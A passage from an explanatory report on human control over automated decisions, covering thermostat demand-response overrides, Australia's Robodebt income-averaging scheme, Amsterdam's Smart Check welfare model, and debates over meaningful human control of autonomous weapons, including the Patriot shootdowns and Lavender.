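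When the utility controls the thermostat, the programme has to include an override. Google's published agreement for Rush Hour Rewards lets customers override an adjustment by turning the thermostat. Colorado Springs Utilities mentions emergencies in the application itself, which asks whether customers will allow small adjustments on days of high demand "or in the event of a system emergency". EnergyHub, which handles enrolment for AC Rewards, now tells Xcel's customers that they can "opt out of any event, any time". Xcel made nearly the same promise in 2022, just before the exception, so the enrolment page alone does not show whether customers could opt out in the next emergency.

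The override button moves the uncertainty from the household to the utility. When the thermostat is locked, the utility knows roughly how much demand will fall, but the household doesn't know in advance how hot the house will get. An override lets the household limit its own discomfort, so the utility has to plan for an unknown number of people dropping out. The utility then has a reason to keep events short and mild, pay customers more, or hold other power in reserve. It can also learn from each refusal. The programme terms in Colorado Springs, which EnergyHub hosts, authorise the companies involved to collect data on whether customers opt out, which is the kind of record a model like Sharma's needs.

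Still, a utility can allow overrides and keep most of the benefit of automation, because that benefit comes mostly from people not having to do anything. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of households during randomly timed peak events. Fully automated homes cut their consumption five times as much as homes where someone had to act. An app for controlling devices made no difference if people still had to use it. An earlier version of the study, *Centralized vs Decentralized Demand Response* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024), describes the difference between the groups as one of defaults. Consumption fell in one group unless the customer objected, but in the others only if the customer took action.

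That result is good for the grid, but it does not necessarily show that households consent. A household that leaves the setting alone may be happy with it or may not have noticed, and the utility gets the same reduction either way. The utility therefore can't learn much about how many people agree by counting overrides, unless it also makes sure they know that an event is under way and that the override button works.

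Even a well-advertised button may suit only occasional events. Demand response will move beyond a few events a year, possibly to continuous management day and night, according to a 2024 conference paper published by ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organisation. Few people would want to approve or refuse every adjustment. A household could instead set a maximum temperature in advance, and the utility's software would have to stay within that limit.

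## Robodebt and the estimated income of welfare recipients

Between 2015 and 2019, Australians who ignored a letter about old welfare payments could end up owing the government thousands of dollars. The Department of Human Services had estimated their income for each fortnight they were on benefits. If the estimate was higher than the income they had declared, they had to prove it wrong or repay the difference. Unlike Xcel's electricity customers, they had not signed up to take part.

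Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt. In July 2023, a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, concluded that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

### A debt made by division

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a benefit depends on what the recipient actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little or nothing. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid over a period, often the whole financial year. The department divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a step called *income averaging*, and compared the result with what the recipient had declared.

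Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly declaring no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. These rates are invented to keep the sums simple.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
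|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850. The 10 percent penalty that the department added to debts brings the bill to A$6,435, although the person owes nothing.

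The annual total is right, and the average would be right too for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. The method fails for people whose work is casual, seasonal or interrupted, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia said this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge. The result could also depend on how an employer filled in a form. If the employer in the example had given the job's exact dates, the department would have spread the A$26,000 over 13 fortnights and found no debt.

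In Robodebt, the human variable was a welfare recipient's fortnightly income. The department replaced the uneven record of that income with a simple formula and treated the difference between the two as money owed. Tustin also replaced an uneven human record with a simple formula, but he kept track of what the formula missed.

### Why the department wanted it

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years and used mismatches as a reason to look at a file. Its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their earnings.

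The comparison produced 866,857 possible overpayments for the three financial years from 2010 to 2013. At 20,000 a year, the officers would have taken 43 years to review them all. The department proposed to do most of the work online, with as little staff involvement as possible, and expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 a case. The government had made cutting debt a priority, and Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, had said he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

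A welfare agency can reasonably look for overpayments, and some recipients did owe money. But the savings estimate was based on the belief that hundreds of thousands of mismatches must contain hundreds of thousands of debts. The Royal Commission rejected this because a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and because officers had probably already recovered most of the money by reviewing the worst 20,000 files each year. A real error did not imply dishonesty either. People with irregular earnings had to report them for fortnights that often didn't match their pay periods, and the evidence before the commission was that welfare fraud was minuscule.

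### The recipient as reviewer

The department made recipients responsible for checking the estimates. It wrote to them, telling them to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure. If they did not reply, or could not explain why it differed from the income they had reported, the department averaged the employer's figure and raised a debt.

Correcting an income estimate could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's own website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. The department had the power to compel employers to produce the records. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says this arrangement reversed the burden of proof, which had previously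 been on the agency.

Agreeing with the letter could be as costly as ignoring it. Many people confirmed the employer's figure because it was what they had earned that year, and nobody warned them that the department would then spread it over fortnights when they had not worked.

The department also made it hard to ask a person for help. After taking advice on "behavioural insights", its staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. The department also told officers to direct people to the website. It sent letters to addresses that former recipients might have left years before. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so even someone who had kept every payslip might not know what to dispute.

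In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department. It treated the lack of a reply as evidence of a debt, unlike the thermostat trials, which had saved electricity by relying on people not to respond. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts by averaging the earnings of 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's view that removing "the human element" was "a key factor in the harm it did". That view is right about the old compliance officers, who could get the facts from an employer before anyone received a bill. Staff who only processed the averaged figure would have added little. The department's manual version of Robodebt in 2015 also relied on the tax data to raise a debt when people did not respond. Meaningful human control would have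 required a reviewer with the pay records, the time to read them and the power to drop the case.

The savings on staff did not last, because the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to answer enquiries. In September 2016 it went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, without having properly evaluated the pilots or tested the screens with users. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name was recorded in two different ways.

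### Warnings from lawyers and tribunals

Officials heard that averaging was unreliable and probably unlawful before the scheme began, and kept hearing it for five years.

| When | Who objected | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy | Sent Cabinet a proposal that omitted averaging and said no new law was necessary |
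| December 2016 to January 2017 | Recipients, journalists and the Australian Council of Social Service | Paused the online system for improvements, defended averaging and resumed |
| Over several years | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Corrected the individual cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | Left the draft unfinished and did not act on it |
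| March 2019 | Government lawyers defending a court case | Recalculated that applicant's debt in the hope of ending the case, and asked for further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser | Stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, in November |

According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, a policy official wrote in November 2014 that averaging "does not accord with legislation", because the law assesses income by the fortnight. To make it lawful, the government would have had to ask parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had been paid. The proposal avoided this with a false statement that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income.

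The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017. Officials at Social Services first gave him a new in-house opinion that averaging was permissible "as a last resort". When he pressed for earlier advice, they gave him the 2014 opinion and said that Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the data. This was untrue, because the plan had always let recipients correct the data. The Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. That information did not show what people had earned in a given fortnight. Ministers nevertheless cited his report for the next two years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

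Some recipients appealed and won, and several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. If the department disagreed, its own rules called for it to refer the cases for possible further appeal. Instead, it corrected the debt of each recipient who won and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had no way to learn of them.

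Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not by itself satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

### Refunds, compensation and blame

According to the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 summary, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. In 2020 it promised to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, to settle a class action. More than half of the people who received a share of the settlement got less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

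The judge who approved that settlement thought there was little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. The Royal Commission then found documents and testimony suggesting that they had known, and the claimants went back to court. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) supports the claimants in part. It found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both cases as serious corrupt conduct but referred neither official for prosecution, because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, of corrupt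 conduct.

The government agreed to a second settlement, which adds a claim for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that involves deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. Beach approved it in June (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). The government will pay another A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered for a share (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). After the A$35 million that the court awarded to the company financing the case, the average share would be about A$3,500. The company has appealed over its payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). Fixed payments are scheduled for October 2026 to March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment must wait until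 at least mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

Money is a poor measure of the harm. Recipients told the court of severe anxiety, hardship and shame at being labelled "welfare cheats". TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the Royal Commission linked the scheme to at least three known suicides. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with a Robodebt. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

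The scheme also failed on the government's own measure. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a party publication, cites the Royal Commission's estimate that it cost A$565 million more than it brought in. That estimate predates the second settlement.

### Amsterdam tests its model

Robodebt relied on crude arithmetic. Amsterdam spent years trying to build a better model, called Smart Check, to pick out which applications for social assistance needed further investigation. The city tested it for bias before using it.

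Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, Smart Check's developers trained it on historical data to find which details were associated with applications that had required further investigation. It used 15 pieces of information to score each new application. An employee then investigated the applications it flagged, so a high score did not by itself refuse anyone a benefit. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so the developers could see what had raised a particular score.

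If investigators used to check migrants more closely, they will have found more problems among them, and a model trained on those cases will learn to flag migrants more often. The developers tried to correct this by *reweighting*, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others during training. Mark's blog summary, *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, reports that the model unfairly targeted migrants and men before the correction, and Dutch nationals and women after it. openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, gives a more favorable account, reporting that the 2023 pilot had positive results on the chosen metrics. Both may be right, since a model can do well on the measures its developers selected and still treat some group worse.

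The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a council that represented the people whom the model would affect most. Its members objected to the use of personal data and the risk of bias, and named variables that could lead to discrimination. Before the pilot, the developers adjusted the model to fit the people it would affect, as those people had asked, but nothing like this happened in Australia.

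Correcting the model's bias could not meet every objection. Suppose the model wrongly flags 120 of 1,000 honest applicants from one group and 80 of 1,000 from another, and the developers adjust it until it flags 100 from each. The same total of 200 honest people still face an investigation. This should satisfy anyone who objected to the gap between the groups, but not someone who thinks a city shouldn't score every welfare applicant in the first place. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, held that second view. He had been informally advising the city for nearly two years when he heard in February 2023 that it planned to score every applicant, and he nearly fell off his chair, according to Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*.

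Smart Check's supporters also had a serious argument. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, told reporters for the Pulitzer Center that he had seen a chance to make the benefits system more efficient and remove bias from it. Staff who choose cases by hand can also be biased, and the judgment of many employees is harder to test than a formula with 15 inputs. Dropping Smart Check did not make the staff's choices fair. But the city council shared the Participatieraad's concerns, and the city abandoned the model after the pilot.

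### Who can contest the model

Before Robodebt, an Australian official who suspected an overpayment had to look for evidence of it, but under Robodebt the suspicion counted as evidence until the recipient produced better evidence. An applicant flagged in Amsterdam did not have to disprove a debt, because an employee still had to investigate. But the applicant was in a weaker position in one respect, because no document can refute a resemblance to people whom the city investigated in the past, whereas an estimated income can be refuted with payslips.

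Some laws now give people the right to have a person review their own case, but that right would not have been enough in Australia. Recipients who reached the tribunal had it and used it successfully, but they could not make the department give up the formula. In Amsterdam, representatives of the people affected could argue about the variables before the pilot began, and elected politicians could end the project. The Participatieraad could only advise, so its influence depended on a council willing to listen.

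The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes that would help people contest both a decision and the model behind it. It said agencies that automate decisions should explain the process in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also wanted welfare agencies to record the basis for their savings estimates and consult advocacy groups before changing the system. Terry Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms since then better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Carney had dealt with welfare appeals as a tribunal member, and his article criticising averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice that the department left in draft.

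Publishing the rules would probably have exposed Robodebt early, because averaging is simple enough to describe in one sentence and refute with one example. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about it in 2017. His reaction at the time was "they can't possibly have done that", as quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

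## Autonomous weapons and the meaning of "meaningful human control"

People could appeal unlawful Robodebt notices, and the government eventually repaid the money it had taken, but a missile strike on the wrong target can't be undone. People therefore have to exercise control over a weapon before it strikes. Since 2013, campaigners and diplomats have called this requirement *meaningful human control*.

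The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be legal. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to the group's 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know what kind of control it meant. The group later set out two premises. The first is that a machine should never apply force without any human control. The second, which is why the group added the word "meaningful", is that a person who presses the fire button whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

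By 2014 the phrase "meaningful human control" had become a central theme of United Nations talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Twelve years later, delegates still disagree about whether to use it.

### Control or judgment

The UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) repeatedly revised its working draft. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has set the target's characteristics beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that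 its users will probably not know whom or what it will strike, or when and where.

The United States prefers the wording of its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, explains why. American officials say no single threshold can suit every weapon. A system that shoots down drones during an attack may need less human input at that moment than a *loitering munition* (a drone that circles until it finds a target) over a crowded city. The officials also argue that the law of war already requires people to tell civilians from combatants, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions. They believe a stricter standard would handicap the United States against enemies who ignore it. In March 2026 the American delegation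 rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

A person can exercise judgment without having control. A commander may decide, after careful thought, to send a weapon against military radars in an area with few civilians. If the weapon then attacks an airport's weather radar, the commander's judgment may have been sound, but nobody controlled the result.

Both sides say they are defending accountability. The United States insists that commanders and operators remain responsible whatever the machine does. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots replies that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. The American term is adequate for a state, which can accept legal responsibility for everything its weapons do. It is less convincing for an individual, because an officer who takes the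 blame for something nobody could have foreseen or stopped is a moral crumple zone.

By the expert group's last session, in September 2026, the argument had come down to the order of words in the draft's requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, Israel objected that the old wording suggested continuous human control while the weapon operates. The new order separates "human" from "control", and the United Kingdom supported it partly because human mechanisms are only one of several kinds of control that a weapon may need. Greece and Canada preferred the original but were willing to accept the change.

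The ICRC said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly.

States can agree on the phrase "human control" and still disagree about what it requires. China says that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. Russia also calls human control important but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

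### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed a definition of meaningful human control that does not depend on where the operator sits. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Suppose a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls, and the instructor would have seized the wheel if the learner had tried to turn left. The learner could not have gone any other way, but still steered the car and is responsible for the turn. Fischer and Ravizza call this *guidance control*. Liu and Xu explain that it requires people to act through a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

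Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to systems made up of people and machines. Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. For a weapon, these reasons include the commander's intention and the law of war. The second, *tracing*, requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one designer or user who can understand both what the system does and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

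A weapon can fail the tracking condition without malfunctioning. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?") relays an ICRC example of a fighter who drops his weapon and surrenders. The law protects him from that moment, but a machine may have to interpret a gesture in context to detect his surrender. If it recognises only his uniform, it will work as designed and attack him, even though the reason for attacking him no longer applies.

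A system could meet both conditions with nobody at the controls, and it could fail both even if an operator approved every action. This makes the definition more demanding than "a human in the loop", but also harder to apply. The operator's reasons, the commander's reasons and legal reasons may conflict, and somebody has to decide which are relevant. For example, a weapon that did not carry out an unlawful order would respond to legal reasons over its operator's. Engineers also can't measure responsiveness to reasons the way McRuer and Krendel measured a pilot's delay.

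In *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2023), Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn the theory into something engineers could use by proposing four properties. The table applies these to an air-defence battery.

| Property | What it could mean for an air-defence battery |
|---|---|
| Designers state the conditions in which the system may act, on moral as well as technical grounds, and it stays within them | It may fire automatically at ballistic missiles, but not while friendly aircraft are crossing the area |
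| People and machines have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's abilities | The crew know what kinds of aircraft the software confuses with missiles |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | The crew answer for a shot only if they had the time and information to reject it |
| The machine's actions have explicit links to people who are aware of their responsibility | A record shows who wrote the classification rules and who chose the firing mode |

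### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, and fires interceptors at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, a person orders each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself unless somebody stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile.

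During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three men aboard them. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait with a crew of two. The second, on 2 April, was an American F/A-18 with one pilot.

According to a British military inquiry published in 2004, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The system sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. In the other incident, the software misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

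The Tornado inquiry found problems that began long before that minute. The classification rules were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although the battery only had to defend against Iraq's. Some of its communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew did not have the fullest available picture of the air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had not taught them to identify false alarms.

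Other Patriot crews had similar training. Kahn and colleagues cite criticism that it consisted of "rote drills" and gave little practice in exercising judgment. This training and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the machine. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. This was automation bias, but the Army's training had also encouraged it. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

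The Army had prepared its crews for heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq and Kuwait was full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alerts would be wrong. A crew trained to trust the system without question would have no reason to expect so many false alarms.

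The tracking condition clearly failed. The Army wanted its batteries to destroy missiles that threatened its soldiers, but the software responded to a flight path that resembled a missile's. The crew were supposed to notice the mistake, but they followed the software.

Tracing is harder to judge. The crew had not learned to recognise false alarms, so the shot cannot be traced to them in the sense that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require. It might be traced to the people who wrote the classification rules, or to those who decided how to train the crews, but only if one of them could have understood how the system would behave among so many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board criticised how the Army operated the system, as well as its procedures, displays and software. So many causes make it difficult to name one responsible person, though the institution is easy to blame.

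### Lavender

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide on one target. According to an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, Israeli intelligence officers in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each target.

Abraham published his account in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. Officers checked a sample of several hundred and found Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then allowed staff to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

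One officer told Abraham that he spent twenty seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The usual check was whether the target was a man. Abraham's sources also said that the army had accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. The Lieber Institute repeats most of these figures to question the American position, because "appropriate" human judgment can become a formality when the machine produces targets faster than people can examine them.

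The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It called the system "simply a database" that helped analysts compare sources of intelligence, and said it was not a list of people the army could attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own directives.

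The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender was for. Their descriptions of the review are easier to reconcile, since an army can require an independent examination and its officers can still complete it in twenty seconds. Six officers with direct experience are a serious source, but they were anonymous. Outsiders cannot settle the question without records of how long each approval took and what the reviewer looked at.

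On the officers' figures, one person spending twenty seconds on each name could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, the work would take more than 2,300 shifts. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. Abraham's sources said the mistakes included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and men who shared a militant's name. Most of these people would pass a check that the target was male.

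### How control becomes nominal

The Patriot and Lavender cases suggest six ways in which people can keep a formal role in a decision but lose control over it.

| What goes wrong | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Too little time | The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide about the Tornado |
| Too many cases | A Lavender reviewer reported handling dozens of targets a day |
| No independent information | The Patriot crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic, and Lavender reviewers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence |
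| Lost skill | Patriot crews practised drills and had little practice in judging doubtful targets |
| No authority to refuse | Lavender reviewers could reject a name, but described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets |
| Control fixed earlier in design | Patriot's designers had decided what would count as a missile before the crew saw the screen |

The evidence is weakest for the lack of authority. The officers described pressure, but nobody reported that a superior had forbidden them to reject a target. "Lost skill" may also be the wrong term for the Patriot crews, because Bainbridge meant skills that fade without use, and the crews may never have acquired the judgment they needed.

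Correcting one of these problems may achieve little while the others remain. For example, extra time is of little use to a reviewer who sees only the machine's conclusion. If a reviewer with separate evidence missed 10 percent of Lavender's errors, about 370 of the 3,700 wrong names would get through. If the reviewer relied largely on the same information as the machine, the chance of missing an error would rise to 55 percent under Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence, and about 2,035 wrong names would get through. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why separate evidence may be worth more than another reviewer.

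Earlier decisions can also be a legitimate form of control. Israel told the expert group that people can exercise judgment when they design the system, set its limits, plan the mission or activate the weapon. That is reasonable if the weapon operates in the conditions those people had in mind. The Patriot battery in Kuwait was using rules that had become unsuitable, and its crew could not easily tell.

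### Too vague, or too slow

American officials have criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous, and Liu and Xu acknowledge that it has no universally accepted definition. A prosecutor would struggle to prove how meaningful an officer's control had been. Panama's delegate answered in September that the idea was neither new nor vague because it had come out of more than ten years of discussion, but the length of the discussion does not show that delegates agree on what the phrase means.

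The law of war already relies on general standards. It prohibits attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, but gives no formula for "excessive". Military lawyers and courts apply the standard to particular facts. The American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise than "meaningful human control", so vagueness is a poor reason to prefer it.

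Negotiators can also make the requirement more concrete without agreeing on a perfect definition. The December draft said states should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. It also said that someone should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon should be able to disable itself, and that it should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. The ICRC admitted that these measures set no exact limits, such as a maximum number of hours, but an inspector could still check whether a commander had set any limit at all.

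In September the ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature". A tank is military wherever it stands, whereas an ordinary house becomes a lawful target only if fighters use it, and may stop being one when they leave. A machine that attacks only tanks therefore needs much less information about its surroundings.

A more serious objection is that human control can lead to deaths. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody is likely to have time to intervene meaningfully. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second and a ship's radar detects it 6 kilometres away. The crew have twenty seconds until impact, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach the missile. If a rule requires a person to approve every shot, approval could come too late, and the people the rule was meant to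 protect could die.

People can also make a worse decision than the machine. The US Navy gave its sailors a larger role in identifying targets with Aegis, a ship-based system with functions very similar to Patriot's. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Russia goes further and argues that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce harm in war.

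Singapore's example is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but people can control a weapon's effects without approving each one. A commander can authorise automatic fire against fast incoming missiles in a defined area for a limited time, after checking where friendly and civilian aircraft are flying. The crew can then leave the shots to the machine. This puts more responsibility on the commander, who needs to know what the system is likely to misidentify as a missile.

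The *Vincennes* case supports letting the machine block a human decision to fire. If Aegis had blocked the shot until somebody resolved the contradiction, the airliner might have survived. Fitts's group wanted machines to check air traffic controllers similarly. Such a block could also stop a crew from firing at a real attacker, so its designers would have to decide which mistake was worse. But a commander could understand and accept that risk in advance without authorizing the machine to fire by itself.

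### The Geneva decision

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group's chair describes its requirement of "control and human judgment" and a broad range of measures to reduce risk. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises the final version for dropping references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations after objections from states including Russia and the United States.

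Removing those words weakens the link with tracking and tracing. A person needs some ability to predict what a weapon will do to control its effects, and an investigator has to be able to trace a decision to find out who was responsible. The law of war may still require predictability and traceability, but a state can now accept the text without accepting that it must design its weapons to provide them. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said it considered that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

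The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted the countries in favour of binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that a single country can prevent an agreement because the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus.

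Early on 21 November, the conference agreed to spend two years drawing up international rules. Some delegations refused the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" a text instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the text should be legally binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the decision a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regrets that the conference did not start treaty negotiations immediately. Both reactions are fair, because the major military powers have agreed to help write rules without committing to follow them.

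Governments still have to decide which weapons to prohibit. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, with limits on the rest. Governments also have not agreed how much a commander must know before activating a weapon, or how large an area it may cover and how long it may operate. In the United States, Anthropic is still fighting its designation as a supply-chain risk, which followed a contract dispute with the Pentagon. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon resisted the company's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and insisted on "any lawful use".

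Even a binding treaty might not apply to a system like Lavender. The December definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The officers who spoke to Abraham described software that suggested names and a person who approved them, so a human was formally in the loop for every strike.

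## Laws that require a human reviewer, and tests of the reviewers

Civilian organisations also have people check what software proposes, as the Israeli army did with Lavender. When software refuses a loan, rejects a job applicant or blocks a driver's account, a *reviewer* may check the result before or after it takes effect. Under European and British law, the affected person's rights depend on whether a reviewer took a real part in the decision. Researchers have been measuring how often people catch software's mistakes since the 1990s, but these laws contain little about how many a reviewer must catch.

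### When a reviewer makes a decision human

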